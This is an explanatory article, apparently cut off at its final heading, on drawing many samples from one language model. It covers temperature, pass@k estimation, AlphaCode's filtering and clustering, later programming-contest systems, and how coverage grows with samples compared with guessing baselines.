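# Repeated sampling from one language model as a source of diverse solution attempts

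## What happens when one model is asked the same question many times?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It usually gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, because it produces every answer through a long series of random draws. Repeated sampling exploits this variation by asking one model the same question many times and looking for a right answer among the results. The practice is best suited to programming and mathematics, where a machine can often check the answers. One complete answer is called a sample, or attempt. For an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with software tools, a sample is one whole run.

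A model can solve many more problems when it is sampled repeatedly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave 164 short Python problems to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem, and produced at least one working program for 70.2% with a hundred samples per problem. AlphaCode, a later system for programming contests, generated up to a million samples per problem. It is much less clear what the extra samples contribute. They might contain different ideas, or they might repeat the same idea with mistakes in different places.

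### How chance enters an answer

A model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary based on the question and the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. In plain resampling, the model, prompt and settings stay the same, so samples differ only because of these random draws.

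Temperature (T) is a setting applied just before each token is drawn. The software divides every token's score by T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities. As a simplified example, suppose a model is asked "What is the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11?" and only three tokens could begin the answer.

| First token | Score | Probability at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 0.8 |
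|---|---|---|---|
| "Complete" (the square) | 2 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| "Differentiate" | 1 | 0.007 | 0.209 |
| "Plot" | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.060 |

At the lower temperature, a hundred samples have less than a 0.5% chance of containing one that opens with "Plot". At the higher temperature, they will contain about six. Chen and colleagues found that these temperatures worked best for a mid-sized version of Codex, 0.2 with one sample per problem and 0.8 with a hundred. The likeliest path is the best choice for a single attempt, but when only one of a hundred samples has to work, more variety is worth some loss of quality in the average sample.

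Temperature applies equally to every token, though, and extra randomness is useful at only a minority of them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half were nearly certain before they were sampled, such as word endings and fragments of formulas or code. The uncertain minority included words like "suppose", "however" and "wait", where the reasoning can change direction. Raising the temperature at those uncertain tokens worked far better than raising it at the others, where doing so could turn the output into nonsense.

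Even at a high temperature, repeated sampling may miss unlikely openings. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to school mathematics problems. At temperature 1, the most likely token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth most likely about 0.000013. Doubling the temperature raised the twentieth token's probability to only about 0.0018, which gives it a 1.4% chance of appearing in eight samples. But when Kim and No forced the model to begin with that token, it answered 85.4% of the problems correctly, compared with 87.7% when it began with the most likely one.

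Samples often differ even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token and should in theory produce the same text every time. In a test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, a large Qwen model answered one request about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and produced 80 distinct texts. The servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. All thousand texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is trivial, but in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, tiny early differences from rounding can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding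 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper.

Some current models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends. Anyone who resamples such a model gets the amount of randomness the provider has chosen.

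### Why one token can settle the approach

Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes all later ones, so an answer that could have taken many approaches at the start rules out most of them as it grows. If the answer to the example begins with "Differentiate", the likely continuations are about derivatives, and completing the square becomes improbable from then on, even though it was the most likely approach before that word. Near the end, when the text already contains (x − 3)² + 2, little can still vary except whether the last line begins with "so" or "hence".

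In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how much a single token can affect a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write an answer. At each token, they then substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from each one. They expected most substitutions to change only surface features, and looked for the few "forking tokens" that change the final answer. In one of their examples, a question about the British head of state, the answer is Queen Elizabeth if the reasoning contains "the current year is 2021" and King Charles if the year is 2024. They found at least one abrupt shift in the likely answer for 27% of grade-school mathematics questions and 63% of questions in a letter puzzle.

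In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has to commit to a strategy early, for example whether to reason in prose or write a Python program, before anything in the text shows which one will succeed. In small reasoning models (models trained to write out their working first), they found that starting with the token "Okay" rather than "To" led to longer answers with more checking and backtracking, and to better results on mathematics benchmarks.

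Some of that effect remains even when the words that come next stay the same. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 tokens of existing reasoning and replaced only the first. In the smallest model they tested, changing an opener typical of long-winded reasoning, such as "Okay", to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%.

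The opening of an answer does not decide everything. Answers that differ in length or in how much they double-check may still use the same mathematical method, such as completing the square. Forks can also come later. Bigelow and colleagues found most of them in the middle of the answer on several tasks, and many near the end on some. Reasoning models can also abandon one idea for another within a single sample. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that such models typically pass through temporary guesses and then settle on a final answer abruptly, often in one step. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that writes one answer and then branches off from a chosen point in it. Later branching points often led to substantially better attempts than early ones. An early token can commit a whole answer to one approach, but how often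 it does is an empirical question.

### Counting the successes

The success rate p is the probability that a single sample from a given model, with given settings, solves a given problem. Some papers use the term differently. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the share of problems that a system ends up solving.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If the samples are independent and each has probability p of solving a given problem, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the average of this probability over the problems.

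A verifier decides which samples are correct. It can be a suite of unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a formal proof, or an answer key for a competition problem. Without a verifier, someone still has to choose which sample to submit, which is called selection. Selection can solve far fewer problems than a verifier would. Chen and colleagues report that, for a version of Codex with extra training, a hundred samples contained a working program for 77.5% of the problems. Submitting only the sample to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and drawing a single sample solved 37.7%. Selection therefore kept only 6.8 of the 39.8 percentage points gained by drawing a hundred samples.

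High coverage also means little unless the number of samples is reported. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage.

Nobody can observe p directly. An experimenter draws N samples, counts the c correct ones, and has to estimate coverage from those two numbers. The obvious way is to take c/N for p and compute 1 − (1 − c/N)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this comes out too low on average, and proposed a different estimate for each problem, which has since become standard:

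pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose two of ten samples are correct and we want to estimate how often a set of three samples would include at least one correct one. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible trios, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures. The other 64 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 64/120, or 0.533. Plugging in the estimated success rate of 0.2 instead gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

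The two formulas differ in whether each of the three samples drawn from the ten goes back into the pool before the next draw. In the first, it does not, so the chance of three failures is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 0.467. In the second, it does, so the chance is 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10, or 0.512. The same failed program can then be drawn two or three times and counted as a new attempt each time.

The plug-in result of 0.488 is exactly right if p is 0.2, but 0.2 is only an estimate from ten samples. Suppose the true p is 0.2 and someone repeats the ten-sample experiment many times, sometimes finding no correct samples and sometimes four. The plug-in results then average about 0.451. The results of the other formula average 0.488, the true value, so statisticians call it unbiased. It is unbiased because any three of the ten samples are themselves three independent draws from the model. Every trio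 therefore fails with probability (1 − p)³, and averaging over all the trios keeps the expected failure rate at that value. A single run can still be well off, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate coverage for up to 100 samples.

### Three ways in which two samples can differ

A count of successes contains no information about how the samples differ from one another. Here are three correct answers to the question about x² − 6x + 11:

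- Complete the square: x² − 6x + 11 = (x − 3)² + 2. A square is never negative, so the minimum is 2.
- Let y = x² − 6x + 11. Then y − 2 = (x − 3)² ≥ 0, hence y ≥ 2, with equality at x = 3.
- Differentiate and set the result to zero: 2x − 6 = 0, so x = 3, and the value there is 9 − 18 + 11 = 2.

An approach is the main idea that makes a solution work, such as completing the square or using calculus. The first two answers share an approach and differ only in surface variation, which means wording, notation and layout. Their first words also differ, so a different first token does not prove that the approach is different. Execution is how an approach is carried out, and it can fail even when the approach is sound. For example, a sample that completes the square but adds 9 instead of subtracting it gets (x − 3)² + 20 and a minimum of 20. If the next sample gets the sign right, coverage increases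 even though the approach is the same.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two people who used this definition to judge the same pair of solutions agreed 80% of the time, which makes it good enough to work with but leaves a fair number of disputable cases.

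Real samples show the same mixture. Chen and colleagues printed eight that Codex wrote for a function that tests whether a number is prime. One is an empty placeholder. The other seven all use trial division, dividing the number by smaller ones and looking for a remainder of zero. Four of these are wrong because they report that 1 is prime. Three of the four are identical, and the other saves time by stopping at the square root. Of the three correct programs, one is essentially the failed loop with an added line that deals with 1, and the other two skip unnecessary divisors. It is debatable whether such a shortcut amounts to a new algorithm, but the programs were correct because they handled the number 1, so the difference between failure and success on this problem was in execution.

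One easy exercise is not enough to establish a general pattern. On a hard contest problem, the obvious approach may be unable to work while an unusual one can, and careful execution then doesn't help until a sample tries the unusual approach. Coverage rises by the same amount whether a sample passes the verifier because it took a new approach or because it had better luck carrying out the same one. Coverage alone therefore doesn't show which of these explains why a hundred samples, or a million, solve problems that one sample does not.

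## How did AlphaCode turn a million programs into ten submissions?

Codeforces, a website that holds weekly programming contests, gives contestants a description of each problem and at least one example test, which is an input with its correct output. The site then runs their programs on a much larger set of hidden tests and penalises wrong submissions, so a system cannot submit every program it writes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's system drew up to a million samples per problem and submitted at most ten. Li, Choi and colleagues also tested what made the samples differ.

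### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode's model learned first from 715 gigabytes of public code, then from about 13,000 old contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. In this second stage, each problem began with header lines that gave a difficulty rating, topic tags such as "greedy" or "binary search", the programming language, and whether the solution that followed was correct.

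Contestants don't see a problem's rating and tags until the contest is over, so AlphaCode chose them at random for each sample, taking tags from the 50 most popular and a rating between 800 and 3500. Half of the prompts specified Python and half C++, and all of them specified a correct solution. For the same problem, one sample might start from "rating 1200, greedy, Python" and the next from "rating 3100, binary search, C++". Sampling at a relatively high temperature added more variety.

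AlphaCode then ran every program on the example tests and threw away those that gave a wrong output, which removed more than 99% of them. With the largest model, which has 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% of samples passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. For some problems, tens of thousands of programs survived, but for about 8% of problems none did.

To choose among the surviving programs, AlphaCode used a second model to write new test inputs for the problem. It ran up to 8,192 of the programs on 50 new inputs and clustered those whose outputs all matched. The correct outputs were unknown, but clustering didn't require them. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it had used its ten submissions. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and took another program from it. Li and colleagues suggest that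 starting with the largest cluster worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same.

The AlphaCode paper's main metric is 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and may submit ten of them. Pass@k lets the system submit all k, so it equals the 10@k score that perfect selection would achieve.

As a made-up example, suppose that 7,000 of a million programs pass the example tests and that 70 of these are fully correct. Pass@k counts the problem as solved. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one 0.07% of the time if drawn from the whole million, and 9.6% of the time if drawn from the 7,000 that passed. If the 70 correct programs form one of the ten largest clusters, with no incorrect programs among them, AlphaCode is certain to submit one.

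### How much the extra samples added

Li and colleagues tested the 41-billion-parameter model on 117 validation problems, which they used while designing the system, and on 165 later test problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with ten submissions.

| Samples per problem | Validation, filtering only | Validation, with clustering | Test, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
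| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | not reported |

With clustering, generating a thousand times as many samples raised the validation score by 13.2 percentage points, or about 15 more problems out of 117. The growth is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points. Going from 100,000 to a million samples added only 2.4 points, or about three problems. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase.

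Pass@k also grew roughly log-linearly, but the growth of 10@k slowed slightly at the largest sample counts. Even with clustering, 10@k remained well below pass@k, because AlphaCode wrote correct programs for some problems but didn't submit any of them. Without filtering, more samples hardly helped, because ten random picks from a larger pool are no better than ten from a smaller one.

Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, where the loss from selection is easier to see. They ran the selection three times on the same samples, shuffling them and clustering with different test inputs each time. In the first run, AlphaCode failed problem 1622A, which has the lowest possible difficulty rating (800), with ten submissions. In the second, which allowed more than ten, it submitted 345 wrong programs before a correct one. In the third,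 it submitted only seven wrong programs first. Across the ten contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% with at most ten submissions per problem, and in the top 48.8% without that limit.

The validation percentages are somewhat too high. Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model had solved and read one accepted program for each. Only 4% were wrong, but 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit. A program can be too slow because it tries every possibility when the contest requires a more efficient algorithm, so some problems were counted as solved by programs that a real judge would reject. This probably explains why the 41-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 samples, solved 31.6% of the eight hardest validation problems, a higher rate than on much easier ones, but none of the twelve hardest test problems. The Codeforces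 results don't have this flaw, because the site judged the programs.

### What the clusters show about the samples

Li and colleagues introduced clustering because picking randomly among the programs that passed the example tests wasted submissions on programs that differed in text but did the same thing. Clustering helped more as the number of samples grew. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference at 1,000 samples per problem (12.4% without it, 12.2% with it), but at a million it raised the score from 24.2% to 28.4%. This makes sense if much of a large pool is redundant. At 1,000 samples, only about six programs per problem passed the example tests on average, so there was usually little to choose from.

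This is good evidence of repeated behaviour, but programs that behave the same way can take different approaches. If both are correct, a program that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours gives the same output as one that splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, so they land in the same cluster. Two programs that use the same algorithm but contain different bugs land in different clusters. The number of clusters can therefore be lower than the number of approaches when several approaches work, and higher when one approach goes wrong in several ways.

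### Can a tag change the algorithm?

The random tags were meant to push samples towards different algorithms. Li and colleagues checked this on a Codeforces problem called *Gregor and Cryptography*. Given a prime P of at least 5, the program has to find two different numbers from 2 to P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. It can search for such a pair, or it can skip the search and output 2 and P − 1, which always works. P is odd, so dividing it by 2 leaves 1, and dividing it by P − 1 also leaves 1.

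The model was sampled first with the tag "brute force" and then with "number theory". The first correct program under "brute force" looped through candidate pairs and tested each one. The first under "number theory" printed an answer directly, without a loop. Over the following 2,048 samples, "number theory" gave 29 correct programs, 12 of them clean solutions with no loop, and "brute force" gave 9, of which 3 were clean solutions with no loop.

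So the tag affected both how often the model succeeded and which programs it wrote, but the evidence for a change of approach is weaker than it seems from the first two programs. Loop-free programs made up 12 of 29 successes (41%) under one tag and 3 of 9 (33%) under the other, which is little difference with counts this small. The tag's main effect was to triple the number of successes, with the share of loop-free programs staying about the same.

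The two showcased programs are also more alike than they look. The brute-force loop happens to try 2 and P − 1 first, so it always stops at its first step and prints the same pair as the number-theory program. AlphaCode's clustering would have put them in the same cluster. The problem is also easy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) lists its difficulty as 800.

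Random tags might help because they make the samples more varied, or because some samples happen to get a tag that fits the problem and works as a hint. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tags across the whole validation set, with 1,024 samples and ten submissions per problem. The columns are three model sizes, in parameters.

| Tags in the prompt | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
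|---|---|---|---|
| A new random set for every sample | 8.2% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| The problem's true tags | 8.1% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| One random set per problem, used for all its samples | 6.0% | 11.9% | 13.3% |

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* concludes that the extra diversity matters, since new random tags for every sample did best at all three sizes. But the margins are small. New tags for every sample beat one random set per problem by 1.6 to 2.2 points, or about two problems out of 117. They beat the true tags by 0.1 to 1.0 points, or about one problem at most.

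Using one random set of tags per problem is also a poor stand-in for plain resampling. If the set is wrong, every prompt for that problem contains the same misleading tags, such as "graphs" for a problem about text. Drawing new random tags for each prompt might do better simply because the prompts don't all share the same wrong tags.

A model with no tags is a fairer baseline, and Li and colleagues report one in a separate experiment that added AlphaCode's features one at a time to a 1-billion-parameter model. Adding tags and ratings lowered the score from 7.7% to 6.8% at 1,000 samples. At a million samples it raised the score from 21.9% to 22.4%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Random tags seem to have lowered the score slightly at 1,000 samples and helped little, if at all, at a million.

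AlphaCode, a common example of repeated sampling, varied the language, tags and rating in its prompts. Its million samples therefore did not all come from the same distribution, and its headline results do not measure plain resampling. The version without tags and ratings comes closer to plain resampling, although it probably still split its samples between Python and C++. That version's score rose from 7.7% at 1,000 samples to 21.9% at a million, so most of the growth did not depend on random tags.

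### What happens when the model is given the idea

Li and colleagues also tested a more specific hint than a tag, by rewriting five problem descriptions to make the required algorithm explicit. One was *Mocha and Math*, in which a girl repeatedly picks a stretch of a number sequence and replaces each number in it with the bitwise AND of that number and the number in the mirrored position. Bitwise AND keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. The goal is to make the largest number in the sequence as small as possible. The best possible result is the AND of all the numbers, and in the rewritten description the task is simply to compute that.

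The 1-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 12% to 55% on this problem, and by factors between 3 and 90 on the other four. The largest of these increases was from 0.95% to 85.38%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often samples found the right idea. Suppose a sample succeeds only if it finds the idea and then implements it correctly, and that implementing it is equally easy whether the sample found the idea or was given it. Then about 12/55, or 22%, of the ordinary samples on *Mocha and Math* would have found the idea, compared with only about 1% on the extreme case. Extra samples on the extreme case would mainly be extra chances to find the right idea, since the model could nearly always write the program once it had the idea.

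The calculation is crude because the rewriting also removed the story around each problem, and some of the original failures may have come from misreading the description. Five problems, two of them written by the researchers, are too few to generalise from. Execution mattered too, because 45% of samples failed even when *Mocha and Math* had become a one-sentence instruction.

### Later systems

Later systems have far surpassed AlphaCode but kept parts of its method. The most similar is AlphaCode 2, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). It also drew up to a million samples per problem with random tags and ratings, but it used a family of models based on Gemini Pro, sampled only C++ programs, and set a random temperature for each sample. Filtering removed about 95% of the programs, leaving about 50,000 per problem. AlphaCode 2 then kept the ten largest clusters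 and used another model's scores to choose one program from each to submit.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Because its models were better, it needed only about 100 samples to match what the original achieved with a million, but it still used a million to reach its own best score. Google DeepMind called the system too costly to operate at scale.

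Reasoning models that can test and repair a program within one sample came later. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two of them on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks worth separate points and allows 50 submissions per problem.

The first system, o1-ioi, competed in the live contest and followed AlphaCode's method. It drew 10,000 samples for each subtask, clustered them by their outputs on generated inputs, and ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function and test results. It scored 213 out of 600 points, placing in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so selection was still a serious bottleneck two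 years after AlphaCode.

The second model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. OpenAI later tested it on the same problems, and it scored 395.64. For each problem, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples and, without clustering them, submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. Within a single sample, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the outputs of its fast one, which replaced some of the checking that o1-ioi did across samples.

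This is a success for training over hand-made selection, as OpenAI says, but o3 still relied on many samples. In a separate test on Codeforces, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. The published results cover 102 problems, of which o3 solved 73. On 46 of those 73, more than half of the samples were correct, so a few samples would have been enough. On 11 of the 73, ten random samples would more likely than not have all been wrong. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, and the ranking still placed one of them among the ten submissions.

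Sampling many programs has held up better than choosing from the largest clusters first. For the 2025 IOI, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues drew 5,000 samples per subtask from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). Ranking clusters by size scored 299.87 points, while submitting random programs scored 300.10. Their own method, in which the model compared pairs of programs from different clusters and the clusters were ranked by number of wins, scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal.

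The comparison with AlphaCode isn't exact, because this system discarded programs that failed to compile but did not filter on the example tests. Still, it suggests that correct programs for hard problems can be too rare to form the largest clusters, or that many wrong programs share a mistake. More samples did help once the ranking was better, as the method with the better ranking scored only 332.27 with 50 samples per subtask instead of 5,000.

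At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the entry's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Google's entry solved 10 problems. Several agents proposed solutions, ran tests and then improved their programs using all the attempts, as Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Both companies gave few technical details, as Samadi and colleagues point out, and a correct first submission may have been chosen from many samples.

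Extra attempts still seem to matter in top-level competitive programming in 2026. In July, an OpenAI system won an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, solving all five algorithm problems, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system was a model with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. After two hours and multiple attempts, the system still hadn't solved two of the problems.

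At the 2026 IOI, an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the system's method, GenCorrect, as repeated rounds of generating, evaluating and refining diverse solutions. On the previous year's problems, GenCorrect had raised a smaller model's score from 291 to 468. Later programs in such a system build on feedback about earlier ones, so they are not independent samples and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply.

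## How much does coverage rise with more samples, and on which tasks?

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how far plain resampling can go on its own, which the scores of contest systems such as AlphaCode don't show. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, with temperature as the only source of variety. They list this reliance on temperature as one thing to improve, and suggest adding higher-level variation such as AlphaCode's random tags.

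### Five tasks

GSM8K contains grade-school math questions with short final answers, and MATH contains harder ones. On both, a sample passes if its final answer matches the answer key. MiniF2F-MATH requires a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. CodeContests consists of programming contest problems with hidden tests. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 issues from GitHub projects, and the model has to edit a project's code so that its tests pass. Each sample is a whole agent run, so Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 samples per issue to limit the cost.

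Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of the issues with 250 attempts per issue, while the best single-attempt system of the time, a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. On the other tasks, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored below GPT-4o with one attempt but overtook its single-attempt score with enough samples. Brown and colleagues also tested much weaker models, including the small Pythia research models, on MATH and CodeContests.

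| Model | Task | Coverage, one sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

Gemma-2B's coverage grew more than 300-fold, but the model still failed 93% of the problems. Pythia's coverage stayed at zero. Resampling helps only if each attempt has some chance of success. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 10,000 samples will include a correct solution about 1% of the time. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia failed because its training data contained too little code.

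The growth was often regular enough to fit with a simple formula. If c is coverage and k is the number of samples, then

ln c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Both are negative when coverage is rising towards 100%. For example, a curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results in the table has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage with five samples, and DeepSeek's model actually reached 29.6%. On this curve, each doubling of the number of samples adds about five percentage points over the whole range from 1 to 250, so coverage looks almost straight on a plot with a logarithmic scale for samples.

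The formula describes averages over problems of very different difficulty, and it doesn't always fit. For example, the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs visibly departs from it. Brown and colleagues also noticed that the curves for models from the same family have similar slopes but are shifted horizontally. If one Llama model needs ten times as many samples to raise coverage from 20% to 30%, another will also need about ten times as many, although the two start from different sample counts.

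### What the extra attempts cost

Several attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one with an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five attempts with DeepSeek's model at each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite cost $10.80 in total ($0.0072 per attempt) and solved 29.6% of them. In the same agent software, a single attempt per issue cost $39 with GPT-4o and solved 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

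The savings disappear as the number of attempts grows. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts per issue would cost $540, more than ten times the cost of using Claude, for about twice as many solved issues. The five-attempt comparison also assumes that the tests will identify the working attempt.

With a fixed amount of computation, the better model size depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

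### How much of the gain is lucky guessing?

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model answers about one in 370 MATH questions correctly on its first try, but with enough tries it apparently solves more than half of them. Yet a Pythia model 75 times larger can't write a single working contest program. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the smaller model does so well on MATH because a fairly small set of common answers covers much of the benchmark.

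Yona and colleagues tested this with a baseline that does not use the question. It ranks the answers in MATH's training set by how often they occur, then submits the k most common ones for every problem. They ran it on the 128 test problems that Brown and colleagues had used and compared it with up to 1,000 of the original samples from each model. All eight Pythia models did worse than the baseline.

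Llama-3-70B-Instruct did much better than the list. Its coverage with 1,000 samples was 97%, compared with 73% for 1,000 guesses. To take account of guessing, Yona and colleagues divide a model's lead over the baseline by the share of problems that the baseline leaves unsolved:

(0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.89

The model solved about 89% of the problems that guessing could not, but most of its lead over guessing came from the first ten samples. Ten samples from Llama followed by 990 guesses reached 91%, and replacing those guesses with 990 more samples added only six percentage points, or about eight problems. Yona and colleagues conclude that models can either solve a problem or do little better than informed guessing.

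The coverage figures don't fully support this conclusion. The list has an advantage over the model because its 1,000 answers are all different, while a model often repeats itself. Even when the list contains the right answer, Llama may have worked out that answer in its five-hundredth sample rather than guessing it, and someone would have to read the reasoning to find out.

Yona and colleagues checked the reasoning in ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that scored below the baseline, and found it invalid in nine. In a question about two cyclists who set out towards each other, the sample reaches 10 = 4x and then wrongly gives x = 5. It is marked correct because the right answer happens to be 5 miles.

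Correct answers from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly came from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct samples on GSM8K, three for each of 35 problems, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Fifteen of these samples came from problems on which at most 10% of samples were correct, where luck should matter most. Of those 15, 11 were valid and one was not. The other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key, which the model had matched by making a mistake. The larger Llama model never matched that key in 10,000 attempts.

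The two checks are compatible, because Llama is a far better model than Pythia and GSM8K is easier than MATH. They suggest that Pythia's 57% is mostly luck and that most of Llama's correct answers on GSM8K are real solutions. They leave some doubt about whether Llama really solved the MATH problems it rarely answers correctly.

Guessing does even better against repeated sampling on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities. Yona and colleagues listed common answers for each type of question. With enough attempts, guessing from these lists found the right answer to more questions than repeated sampling from the models they tested, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some types of question have few possible answers, so a list soon reaches the right one, while a model that lacks the fact may keep repeating the same wrong answer.

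Such a list would not help with a Lean proof, a contest program or a software fix, where a correct answer is long and specific to the problem. The gains on MiniF2F-MATH, CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite are therefore better evidence that repeated sampling finds real solutions. Gemma-2B's rise from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests is small in absolute terms, but it is harder to attribute to guessing than Pythia's 57%.

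Tests for code also have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues have "flaky" tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. A fix that doesn't sort the items passes only if they happen to come out in the expected order, and 250 attempts allow many chances for that. The results were similar without the flaky issues.

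On CodeContests, the tests often reject correct programs. Some tests accept only one of several valid outputs, and others use inputs that break the rules in the problem description. Of 122 problems for which the dataset includes correct Python solutions, 35 have at least one such solution that fails the tests. On these problems, an extra sample can raise coverage because its output happens to be one the tests accept, even if its idea and execution are no better than those of earlier samples.

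### Finding the right answer in the pile

Without a way to check answers, most of the extra coverage doesn't lead to more correct final answers. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting a final answer on MATH: a majority vote, the highest rating from a separate scoring model (a reward model), and a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best selection method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears three times in 10,000 samples, and the reward model was no better at picking out rare correct answers.

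### Repeated runs of newer models

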